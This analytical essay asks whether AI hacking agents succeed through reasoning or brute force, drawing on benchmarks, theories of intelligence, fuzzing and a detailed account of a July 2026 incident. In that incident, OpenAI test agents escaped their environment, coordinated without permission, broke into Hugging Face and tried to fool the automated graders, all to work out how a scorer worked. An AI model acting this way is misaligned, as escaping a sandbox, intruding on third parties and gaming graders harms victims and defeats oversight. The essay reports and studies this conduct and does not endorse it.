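OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that it scored only 39% on a version of the test that used vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Recall could explain part of the gap, because public explanations of older flaws have had more time to appear and end up in training data. The recent flaws may also be harder. In either case, the 39% score is better evidence of reasoning than the 100% score.

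Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is an outside evaluation on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no intended route to a solution. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a success rate of 14% on Easy challenges, 15% on Medium ones and 17% on Hard ones. Astra's rates were 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges. The difficulty labels are evidently rough, since the older model did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. But the improvement at every level below Elite is hard to attribute to recall alone, and it fits the prediction that a model with better judgement gets further on the same targets.

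### What outside users confirm

Most of the detailed evidence for this view comes from companies that sell the models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested those companies' claims against public evidence and reached a different conclusion about exploiting flaws than about finding them.

It combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the existing trend in exploitation, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Its conclusion about finding flaws was much less certain. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded high-severity and critical vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic's partners gained access. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the partner programme. More spending on older models might have found many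 of the same flaws, and the security company AISLE says that even some small open models can recognize several of Anthropic's showcase examples.

The partners' reports are favourable but support different parts of the argument. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, but said it had found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. This is mainly a claim about speed, and it covers OpenAI's models too. A better sign of directed reasoning is that both Palo Alto Networks and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare saw Mythos Preview combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. To do that, an agent has to work out how exploiting one flaw makes it possible to exploit the next.

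The least favourable result comes from cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its maintainers accepted only one of the model's five reported vulnerabilities, and it was of low severity. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools had. Those tools had already examined cURL's code, which is among the most heavily audited in the world, so there may have been few flaws left to find. Even so, one might expect a model with much better reasoning to find more of what the others had missed. Epoch AI therefore thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. It attributes the fewer false alarms partly to the model's skill at writing exploits, which lets it test whether a suspected flaw is real.

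## Whether persistent trial and error counts as intelligence

Two people can agree on everything that happened in a hacking run and still disagree about whether the agent was intelligent. Mythos Preview may have found the OpenBSD flaw only once in about 1,000 runs. Some readers will credit persistence, and others will credit the reasoning in the successful run. They disagree partly about what "intelligence" means, which computer scientists, philosophers and psychologists were debating long before language models existed. Their views differ mainly in how they treat the searcher's prior knowledge and whether they judge a search by its results or its method.

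### Intelligence as a saving in search

In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon held that intelligent systems solve problems by searching. On their account, a problem consists of a test that recognizes a solution and a generator that produces candidates, and people have a problem when they could recognize a solution but can't immediately produce one. Hacking tasks fit this description closely, because the success check is the test and the agent is the generator.

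Every searcher has limited time, so the order in which it tries candidates matters. Newell and Simon consider a system intelligent to the extent that it makes real solutions likely to appear early, which they describe as "making wise choices of what to do next".

Newell and Simon use the example of a simple equation, such as 5x + 3 = 2x + 15. A solver could try numbers until one fits. A better method is to subtract 2x from both sides, subtract 3 and divide by 3, which gives x = 4. This method relies on the rule that doing the same thing to both sides of any such equation preserves the solution. The solver also compares the current equation with the desired form, "x = a number", to decide what to remove next. They still count this as search, even though it involves no wrong steps.

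When a problem's solutions are scattered at random, one searcher can do better than another only by luck, so intelligence doesn't help. Cziko's *Without Miracles* gives the example of a thief with a stolen bank card and 10,000 possible codes, where a wrong code gives no clue to the right one. Passwords are different because people choose them, often badly. The FortiGate attacker tried commonly reused passwords, which was slightly more intelligent than trying random ones.

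The amount of search an agent does is, by itself, weak evidence of whether it is intelligent. Newell and Simon noted that chess programs sometimes examined a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred. The amount should be compared with how much search the problem would have taken without intelligence. A run of 50 million tokens can still be highly selective if the number of possibilities is vast. By this standard, Mythos Preview showed intelligence in its FreeBSD exploit even though it ended by guessing, because it had first cut about 4.3 billion possibilities to a few.

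Newell and Simon also thought that recognition could replace search. Research suggested that a chess master knows around 50,000 patterns of pieces, each of which brings suitable moves to mind. On this view, an agent that recognizes a familiar type of bug is using its intelligence. Song (2025) similarly argues in *Where to Search* that language-model agents often search a space that prior knowledge has already narrowed, although the tests cover only a small grid puzzle and an equation-fitting task.

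A searcher can also save effort by finding a better way to represent the problem. Suppose someone removes two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying every arrangement would take a lot of patience. But the missing corners are the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the task is impossible. An agent makes a similar change when it stops feeding inputs to a program and reads the code to work out which inputs could matter.

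### Chess, where brute force seemed to win

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon described two strategies for a chess program. The program could examine every legal move to a fixed depth, or only the moves that looked promising. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each player means considering 30^6 lines of play, or 729 million. Considering only five promising moves each time reduces this to 5^6, or 15,625. Shannon expected the exhaustive strategy to produce a slow and weak player. Twenty-five years later, Newell and Simon also thought it unpromising, though they knew of nothing in theory that ruled it out.

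In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) contains two opposing explanations. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan credits "brute calculating ability". Simon and Munakata, writing separately, credit chess knowledge for most of the improvement since Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov the year before.

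Simon and Munakata start from the fact that Deep Blue's speed had only doubled in that year. After discarding moves not worth examining, it considered about four or five continuations at each turn. If a program considers b continuations per turn, doubling its speed lets it look ahead log 2 / log b more turns, which is half a turn when b is 4 and slightly less when b is 5. Such a small gain could hardly explain the change that Kasparov and other grandmasters noticed, especially Deep Blue's new ability to adapt its play to different kinds of position. Simon and Munakata pointed instead to its library of openings, its evaluation of positions and its recognition of patterns.

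This is a good argument, although Simon had a theory to defend and the two of them had to infer much of the improvement from how Deep Blue played. But it explains only why Deep Blue got better. Even if knowledge accounted for most of a year's progress, enormous speed could still have been essential to winning. Similarly, if a hacking agent does better with a new model than with an old one, given the same number of attempts, better judgement may well explain the gain, but both models may still need a lot of attempts.

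Others accepted that Deep Blue had won but denied that it was intelligent. *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, a post on the Humanist mailing list, quotes the IBM researcher Murray Campbell as saying that there was "no psychology at work" in the machine. The post also contains the rejoinder that if Deep Blue doesn't count as intelligent because it works on different principles from a human mind, then the Wright brothers did not achieve artificial flight either, because their aeroplane was not much like a bird.

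McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, makes a fuller case against critics who said that Deep Blue had no intelligence because it searched "blindly", without understanding the position. McDermott, who taught artificial intelligence, answers that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. A single neuron, for example, shows no insight. He also doubts that grandmasters know how they find their moves. Suppose that a grandmaster unconsciously compares each position with 10,000 studied ones until the right one "just occurs" to them. People would call that insight, while a computer making the same comparisons would look laborious, but McDermott thinks the computer would be just as intelligent if it reached essentially the same results.

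McDermott still thought Deep Blue was at most a "little bit" intelligent, because it was so narrow. It could win a game but could not recognize a chess piece or talk about how it had won. That objection has much less force against agents built on general-purpose models, which can also write software and explain their findings. But McDermott's defence shows only that intelligence can consist of blind steps. Trying every code for a bank card also consists of blind steps, so something else has to distinguish it from intelligence.

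### A machine that only looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block proposed that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he argued against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types.

Block imagined programmers who list every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which at least one side's replies make sense. The list is immense but finite, and a simple machine stores it. When someone types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After each reply, it does the same with the conversations that match everything said so far. The machine would converse as sensibly as a person, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every line.

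Block makes the same point with a player called Jones, who faces two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones seems to be a genius until someone notices the trick. Similarly, when an agent reproduces a published exploit, its success mostly reflects the intelligence of the exploit's author. But Block says that if engineers give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own.

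Block's own arithmetic suggests that a hacking agent is not a giant lookup machine. He supposes that an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, each with 10^15 possibilities, which makes 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block needs the machine only to be logically possible, but a lookup table can explain a real agent's success only if the table could exist. Software also has too many possibilities to list. If programs differed in only 300 yes-or-no details, there would be 2^300 possible programs, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No training data could include an attack for each of them. The OpenBSD flaw was also new, so there was no published attack to look up.

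A weaker form of the comparison is harder to dismiss. Block suggests that a machine with a modest store of conversations and a "bag of tricks" might do as well as most people in a test. An agent might likewise combine memorized attacks with a few simple rules for adapting them. How intelligent such an agent is depends on how much adapting the target requires, and Block does not say how much is enough. He thinks intelligence needs a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps involving abstract principles of problem solving, but admits he can't define that richness.

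Block also considers a definition based on Newell and Simon's work, in which a system is intelligent if it responds sensibly without letting its search grow exponentially. He finds this too generous if a system need only postpone exponential growth, since a well-compressed lookup machine might qualify, and too strict if it must avoid that growth altogether, since humans might not qualify. Newell and Simon themselves said that selectivity usually only postpones the growth. Their account works better as a matter of degree, with more intelligent systems postponing the growth for longer, than as a pass-or-fail test.

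### Counting what the system already knew

Newell and Simon gave a system credit for using stored knowledge. François Chollet, an AI researcher, treats that knowledge as a cost. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the technical details, his measure is an average over many tasks of

(skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) / (prior knowledge + experience).

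If two agents become equally good at attacking equally unfamiliar targets, but one needs 10,000 units of knowledge and experience and the other needs 100, the second scores 100 times as high on Chollet's measure of intelligence. Chollet argues that developers with unlimited prior knowledge or training data can give a system almost any level of skill, which hides how well it copes with something new. Unlimited computing power can also produce skill, since a program that tries everything needs little understanding. Chollet leaves computing power out of his main formula but suggests it as a possible addition, along with the risk involved in gaining experience. Risk would be an important addition for hacking, because a failed attempt on a live network can end the whole operation.

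Frontier models learn from huge amounts of code and security writing, so they would probably look less intelligent on this measure than their successes suggest. One objection is that the measure ignores what a system can achieve. If an agent breaks into a bank's network, it doesn't help the bank to know that the agent needed a vast library of old flaws to do it. Chollet could reply that skill predicts how well a system does on problems like those it has prepared for, while intelligence, meaning efficient learning, should also help it cope when defenders introduce something unfamiliar.

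Counting prior knowledge against an agent is also awkward in practice. A model learns about memory errors once and can then use that knowledge on every target. The agent looks inefficient if all of that learning is counted against each target, but efficient if it is divided among thousands of targets. People also start with a great deal of prior knowledge, from evolution and from school. Chollet proposes comparing systems that start with similar knowledge, which is hard to arrange for a language model and a human expert.

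### Trial and error as the source of knowledge

In 1960, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that all new knowledge comes from blind variation and selective retention, which means trying things without knowing which will work and keeping those that do. His reason, which Cziko quotes, was that going beyond existing knowledge involves "fumbling in the dark". This gives blind trying a much larger role than the views discussed so far, which treat it as something intelligence helps a searcher avoid.

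Put that way, the claim may be true by definition, since nobody can already have knowledge that is new. Cziko thinks it can be a real hypothesis, because people could conceivably gain knowledge in other ways, such as by passively absorbing associations between ideas. He also thinks Campbell sometimes went too far. One can make a key by putting a blank into a lock and using the marks the lock leaves on it, so the lock shapes the key directly, without trial and error. Cziko thinks the same is true of neural networks trained by backpropagation, which adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors. Language models are also trained this way. However, he notes that such networks can get stuck on a poor solution and need a random change to escape.

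Campbell never said that blind tries had to be random, as Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, points out. He never defined "blind" precisely either, so Simonton, a psychologist who has long championed the theory, supplies a measure. It uses three numbers between 0 and 1: how likely the person is to come up with the idea at the outset (p), how useful the idea turns out to be (u), and how much the person already knew about its usefulness (v). The idea's "sightedness", the opposite of blindness, is

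s = p × u × v,

and its creativity is

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v).

When an agent recalls a working exploit at once and knows that it works, all three numbers are 1, so its sightedness s is 1 and its creativity c is 0. An unlikely idea that turns out well, with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5, has a sightedness of about 0.05 and a creativity of about 0.41. On these definitions, recall is perfectly guided but not at all creative, and a surprising discovery has to be partly blind. Blind tries in an agent's log therefore don't disqualify its discoveries from counting as creative.

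Campbell's supporters can also account for well-guided searches. *The Principle of Blind Variation* accepts that people solving practical problems usually have some idea of what will work, but argues that this knowledge came from earlier trial and error. That is plausible for hacking, where models have learned from decades of human attempts. But if all guidance counts as old trial and error, the theory cannot distinguish an expert from someone guessing passwords. It may explain where the expert's knowledge came from, but the debate about agents concerns what happens during the attack.

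Gabora (2013) raises a different objection and argues that each of Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* changed the standards by which he judged the next, so he was not selecting the best from a set of rival variants. A single run by an agent resembles this, because an error message can change what the agent looks for next. Separate runs fit Campbell's model better. If the harness clears the agent's memory each time, no run affects another, and the success check selects the ones that worked. The variation across a large batch of runs can therefore be blind even when the agent directs its search well within each run.

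Psychologists had already studied whether animals solve problems by insight or by trial and error. Edward Thorndike shut cats in puzzle boxes and timed their escapes over repeated trials. According to Fandom's psychology encyclopedia, he reasoned that a cat with insight would suddenly start escaping quickly, while a cat using trial and error would improve gradually, as his cats did.

Wolfgang Köhler reached a different conclusion from his work with chimpanzees on Tenerife, which he began in 1913 and described in *The Mentality of Apes*. New World Encyclopedia's *Wolfgang Köhler* recounts how the chimpanzee Sultan failed to reach some fruit with a short stick, tore at a piece of wire, and eventually used the short stick to fetch a longer one that reached. Köhler thought apes could use insight as well as trial and error, although Sultan succeeded only after some failures. Cziko adds that chimpanzees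 often solved such problems faster when they could see the stick and the banana at the same time. He also notes that calling this "insight" does little to explain the thinking behind it, as Köhler later admitted.

Köhler's finding suggests that signs of insight depend partly on how much of the problem the solver can see. An agent with a program's source code can see more than one probing a remote server, so the same model might reason its way through the code but rely on trial and error with the server.

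Thorndike's test does not transfer directly to agents. Many hacking tasks give no credit until the flag appears, so even blind guessing ends in sudden success. Thorndike looked at what happened on later trials, after the cat had escaped once. An agent whose memory is wiped between runs cannot improve from one run to the next, however well it reasons within each run.

### Ptacek's mixed view

In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, an essay published on 30 March 2026, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek combines several of these ideas and predicts that agents will soon do much, perhaps most, of the work of finding serious flaws. Jericho (2026), another practitioner, agrees with him in a response, *Vulnerability Research Isn't Cooked; It's Burned Beyond Recognition*, but thinks he leaves out another major development.

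Ptacek writes that a frontier model already encodes how large software systems fit together and which classes of bug have been documented, before it is given a target. An agent then finds a flaw by matching code against those patterns and working out whether an attacker could reach the weak spot. Finally, an attempt at an exploit either works or fails, and an agent "never gets bored". In his summary, Willison calls this last element brute force. Ptacek does not use the phrase, but he compares repeated runs to pulls on a slot machine.

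Ptacek's main example is a short script that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used with Claude Opus 4.6. It was a simpler version of the file-by-file search that Carlini's team ran with Mythos Preview. A second pass checked every report, and Ptacek puts the success rate at almost 100%. This presumably means that nearly all the confirmed reports were real, since nobody knows how many flaws the model missed. Changing the starting file varied each run's path through the code, which is close to Campbell's blind variation, and the second pass served as the selection step. Within each run, the model relied on the kind of recognition that Newell and Simon described.

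Ptacek had expected agents to need specialized analysis tools, but Carlini did without them. Ptacek takes this as support for the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in 2019 that methods relying on more data and computing power eventually beat those built on human expertise. This conflicts less than it first seems to with Simon and Munakata's view of Deep Blue, because the model also had a great deal of expertise. The model acquired it by training on other people's code and writing, whereas much of Deep Blue's chess knowledge came from specialists who worked on the program.

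The researchers Ptacek consulted agreed with the direction of his forecast but doubted how far it would hold. One thought that layered defences would keep exploits difficult even after flaws became easy to find, and that people with specialized tools would have the advantage. Mythos Preview's failure to produce a remote Linux exploit is consistent with the point about defences. Another researcher expected agents to produce variations on documented techniques and wondered whether they could rediscover the many undocumented ones. Ptacek accepts that this may leave room for the very best humans, but replies that most exploit development is not new science and that the most important findings in his own career tended to be boring.

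The mixed view is probably right, but it is more informative if the factors multiply each other's effects than if it means only that every factor matters a bit. An agent's average number of successes is the number of attempts times the chance that each one succeeds, so halving either halves the successes. Asking what share of the success came from persistence therefore makes no sense, just like asking how much of a field's area comes from its length. But one can still ask how many more successes an extra 1,000 attempts or a better model would bring, and what each would cost.

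### Three questions behind one word

People who argue about whether hacking agents are intelligent may be asking how the agents succeed, whether succeeding that way counts as intelligence, or how dangerous the agents are. Answering one of these questions often doesn't answer the others.

Experiments and records of agents' actions can help show how agents succeed, but whether their method counts as intelligent also depends on the standard used. For example, an agent might find a new flaw by recognizing a familiar type of bug after many failed runs. Newell and Simon would credit the recognition, while Chollet would first ask how much training that recognition had required. Block would ask how much of the work the agent did for itself, and Campbell would regard the failures as a normal part of discovery. They could all accept the same account of what the agent did and still disagree about whether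 it was intelligent, so evidence from more runs might not bring them closer to agreement.

The danger also depends on other things, such as who has the agent, what it can reach and how well its targets are protected. If someone could build a version of Block's machine that stored a working attack for every system, it would be no more intelligent than the original, but it would be a catastrophe. The FortiGate attacker showed little skill and still got into hundreds of networks. An agent that makes a brilliant discovery on an isolated test machine harms nobody if its operators report the flaw and the software's maker fixes it in time.

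Confusing these questions can lead to bad decisions. A company with a thousand forgotten servers has no reason to relax because an attack was "only brute force", since those servers may be unable to withstand brute force. Someone who sees the damage from such an attack may also overestimate the agent's intelligence, and spend money on defences against ingenious exploits when the attacker used an old password.

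## The 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, read both ways

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can turn software flaws into working exploits. Some of the agents got out of their test environment and onto the internet. Although nobody had asked them to, they then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material connected with the benchmark.

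Both companies later published long accounts of the attack, but people still disagree about how skilled the agents were. Willison (2026) called the attack "very sophisticated". In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, Kyle Ryan of the security startup Pensar calls it "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense".

### Why the action count gives no success rate

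Hugging Face, the victim, published its reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. In the summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the company's engineers report recovering about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and grouping them into about 6,280 clusters. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* rule out reading these actions as 17,600 attempts to break in, nearly all of which failed.

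| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | leaving the test environment and setting up outside it |
| 10 July | 1,135 | reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | entering Hugging Face and spreading through its systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | copying data, securing access and cleaning up |

According to OpenAI, the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. They took 4,914 actions, or 28% of the total, in the two days before that, and most of these had nothing to do with getting past Hugging Face's defences.

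Many of the other 12,699 actions were not attempts to break in either. Once the agents were inside, listing files or checking an account's permissions also counted as an action. The Next Web reports that every destructive cloud command they issued was a "dry run", which shows what a command would do without executing it. A dry run doesn't gain an agent any access, but it can help the agent decide what to try next.

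The success rate also depends on what counts as a success, which is unclear. If the whole intrusion is one success, the rate is one in about 17,600 actions. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and counting each server as a success makes the rate about one in 430. Neither figure estimates p, because the actions were not repeated attempts at one task.

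Many agents carried out the intrusion. Hugging Face's engineers write about "the agent", but the company's earlier *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a swarm of short-lived environments. The best count comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records and found that about 1,200 agents had started working together without permission, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

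The 17,600 actions average about 25 for each of the 700 agents, which looks far too low given that Wijk and colleagues describe the agents' transcripts as extremely long. The real total was presumably much higher, because Hugging Face's engineers counted only the actions they could recover from logs on one outside machine that the agents had used.

The formula for pass@k requires independent attempts, and the agents' attempts were not independent. The agents passed results to each other, so one agent's discovery improved the others' chances. They also repeated each other's work, and one agent that acted as a coordinator noted "too many duplicate efforts". Suppose 700 agents each make one attempt with a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9%. If the agents are instead split into groups of seven, and the members of each group try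 the same thing and succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 100 attempts and the chance drops to 63%. Shared discoveries would raise it by an unknown amount.

### The volume reading

The attack's "autonomy and endurance" impressed Ryan. Other security researchers who studied the timeline thought the techniques were old ones that any capable human team would use. The Next Web, borrowing from the news site TechCrunch, compares the agent to a bear that tries every cooler on a campsite and needs only one to open. This again explains success by the many attempts an agent can make with little effort, here against a single victim.

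Hugging Face's engineers similarly remarked that the successful path was hidden among thousands of failed ones, in a passage the blogger skybrian excerpts in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. They thought agents let an attacker test more paths and replace the failed ones faster. But replacing failed paths faster would help both directed and blind searches.

The volume reading also depends on weak targets, and there were plenty. Speaking about accounts on other services that the agents used or read along the way, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that it "wasn't so much a breach as the front door was left open". Hugging Face had weaknesses too. OpenAI reports that one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. Later, a single stolen credential gave the agents administrator rights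 in several Hugging Face clusters because someone had misconfigured it. noze considers that mistake more useful to the agents at that moment than every unknown flaw they had found.

OpenAI's findings about persistence support this reading better than the experts' impressions do. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to cooperate with other agents, carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the test, is comparable in scale but played a much smaller part. The difference in training may explain this, but OpenAI was also trying to improve other abilities in the research model, which could have included hacking.

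Persistence mattered most on tasks that the agents couldn't do. OpenAI says that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. They make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that came up in the agents' exchanges. The chance that an agent joined these exchanges could also rise with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed it. Persistence helps explain why the agents kept looking for a way to pass, but it explains less about how they got into Hugging Face, since a longer run gives an agent more time to think as well as more chances to try things.

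### The directed reading

The choice of target is the hardest part of the intrusion to explain by the volume of attempts. The FortiGate attacker scanned the internet and broke in wherever that worked. These agents chose one company because they inferred that it might host the benchmark's models, datasets and solutions. The guess was good, since they found five datasets there that appear to be connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark. Working out where to look mattered here much as reaching the right file did in the OpenBSD search, because a million attempts on another company would not have made up for a wrong guess.

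The guess was fairly obvious, though, since many people would look on Hugging Face for an AI dataset. In May, an agent in a separate training run had gone there to find a missing file, for much the same reason.

Even so, Shea-Blymyer says in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that the attack showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a hacking operation that used a language model. That doesn't contradict his remark about the front door, because an agent can choose its own target and then get in through whatever is open. But an attack can be autonomous without being intelligently directed, as when a script guesses passwords all night without supervision.

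The agents also found previously unknown flaws, both in software that OpenAI used and at Hugging Face. Willison notes that the maker of one affected product credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws in a single release, though some of those may have come from checks that OpenAI made afterwards. The agents can't have simply recalled flaws that were previously unknown, but they could have found them by making many attempts, since tools that feed programs random inputs also find new flaws.

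The order of events on 11 July is more informative. Without running any commands, one agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal confidential information, including credentials. Another confirmed that a different flaw would let it run commands, but stopped there. Soon afterwards, an agent used that flaw. Control of one server gave the agents credentials for other systems. According to OpenAI, they went from running code in one place to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

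Those steps could not have worked in a random order, because later ones depended on access from earlier ones. But Hugging Face's engineers say the agent followed a "standard escalation shape" once inside. New access was also a sign that a step had worked, and, as with Simon's safe, such feedback would have helped a clumsy searcher too.

OpenAI also describes an agent that retrieved data by combining several ordinary public web services in an unexpected way, which is harder to explain as following a standard playbook. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, takes a position between the two camps. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, he says he thinks the agent didn't invent a wholly new method but stood out for combining several vulnerabilities and persisting toward its goal.

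Supporters of the directed reading can also point out that the agents changed route when they were blocked, for example by switching to an indirect connection when they could not send traffic out directly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a blind searcher with a list of alternatives would also change route. It would be evidence of direction if the block had given the agents a reason to choose that particular alternative.

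The agents' biggest mistake may be better evidence of directed intelligence than some of their successes. Hugging Face's engineers believed that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. By then, the agents already had a way to produce the flags they needed, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked a company because of a check that, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on. This was bad judgement, but it was not blind search, because the agents were acting on a theory about how the scorer worked.

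### What noise is evidence of

Ryan called the agent "insanely noisy", and a quieter human intruder would have been much harder to catch. Nico Waisman, the chief information security officer at XBOW, disagrees with the natural reading that the noise was a sign of limited skill. He says the agent was not being sloppy and "simply had no reason to be quiet".

Noise is strong evidence of blind search only if a skilled attacker in the same position would probably have been quieter. Suppose that blind search is noisy 95% of the time, and that a skilled intruder who needs to avoid detection is noisy 20% of the time (both figures are invented). Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely should be 83% confident in blind search after seeing a noisy attack. But a skilled agent that loses nothing by being noticed might be noisy 90% of the time, and then the same attack should raise confidence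 in blind search only from 50% to 51%.

The agents' behaviour mostly supports Waisman. They did try to hide some actions that they thought would lower their scores, but OpenAI found that they were trying to fool the automated graders, with little sign of any attempt to fool human reviewers. They may also have considered Hugging Face's defenders, since the last day's activity included cleaning up. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious as it mapped out what it could do, which doesn't fit the comparison to a bear on a campsite very well.

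Some of the noise came from the number of agents. The recovered actions average one every 22 seconds, a frantic pace for one person to keep up for four and a half days. But hundreds of agents were at work, so each could have spent a long time considering its next move.

Noise can even help an intruder. Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits says the hard part for defenders may now be "pulling the real attack out of the noise". Hugging Face's tools picked up signs of the attack but failed to alert a person in time, which Jamieson O'Reilly of the security firm Dvuln called "the exact gap between seeing and stopping". Being noisy therefore did little to hinder the agents. Direction should matter most when an intruder has few attempts, and nobody knows whether the agents could have succeeded if an alarm had shut them out after their first hundred actions inside.

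### Weighing the two readings

The choice of Hugging Face, the mistaken theory about the scorer, and the odd combination of web services are hard to explain without directed reasoning. None of the evidence for brute force is as hard to explain without brute force. Long hours, many failures, old techniques and exposed passwords are to be expected from brute-force search, but also from a capable team with plenty of time and no need to hide.

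Volume may still have been essential. Seven agents that reasoned just as well might have failed where 700 succeeded, and there was no smaller attack to compare with this one.

Calling the intrusion a defensive failure doesn't settle the matter either, because a skilled attack could have met poor defences. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026), a security engineer, argues that almost everything OpenAI's report presents as a capability depends on both the model and the environment it ran in. Horatau is mainly criticising OpenAI's test environment, but the point applies to Hugging Face too. An attempt's chance of success depends on the target as well as the agent, and a badly configured credential raises that chance for any attacker who reaches it.

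The same search can also look directed or brute-force depending on which published evidence one reads. OpenAI lists the successful steps in order and mentions a variety of unsuccessful attempts without saying how many there were. This makes the search look well directed, because most of the dead ends are left out. The total of 17,600 actions, given without the reasons for them, makes it look like brute force. The Next Web reports that most of the actions failed, but gives no count.

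The agents' reasoning would help, and Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that contained it. That was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also let them publish only thirty verbatim extracts of the reasoning. Researchers who study benchmark runs can follow each of an agent's actions, including the failures, but outsiders can't do that here. For instance, they can't tell whether the agent that first found a way to run commands at Hugging Face had tried a few ideas first or hundreds.

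## How agents compare with fuzzing

Researchers know far more about how fuzzing searches for flaws than about how the agents searched at Hugging Face. Fuzzing tests a program by trial and error, automatically feeding it huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. Böhme and Falk (2020) report in *Fuzzing* that Google had fuzzed software continuously on more than 25,000 machines since 2016 and had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in other open-source projects. If agents still find flaws in such software, it can't be simply because they try more inputs.

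### How a fuzzer searches

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, which means that they keep track of which parts of the program each input reaches. They repeat a simple cycle:

1. The fuzzer starts with some sample inputs, called seeds. For a video player, these might be ordinary video files.
2. It picks a seed and changes it at random, for example by altering a few bytes.
3. It runs the program on the changed input and records which branches of the code the input reaches.
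4. If the input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds. Otherwise, it usually throws the input away.
5. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input so that someone can examine the bug.

Many memory errors don't crash a program straight away, so testers add sanitizers, which are extra checks inserted into the program to expose bugs (Böhme and Cadar, *Fuzzing*, 2020).

The fourth step makes this more than blind guessing. Suppose a program accepts a file only if it begins with four particular bytes, which it checks one at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values. Once the fuzzer gets the first byte right, the program runs new code to check the second, so the fuzzer keeps that input and builds on it. This new coverage plays the same role as the clicks of Simon's faulty safe. If every change falls on the right byte, the fuzzer needs about 256 tries per byte, or roughly 1,000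 in total.

If the program compares all four bytes in a single step, a fuzzer gets no feedback when only some of them are right. The four bytes have 256^4 possible values, about 4.3 billion, and a fuzzer that picks them at random needs that many tries on average. At 1,000 tries a second, this takes about 50 days, and an eight-byte value would take about 580 million years. Someone who reads the code can see the required value and needs only one try in either case.

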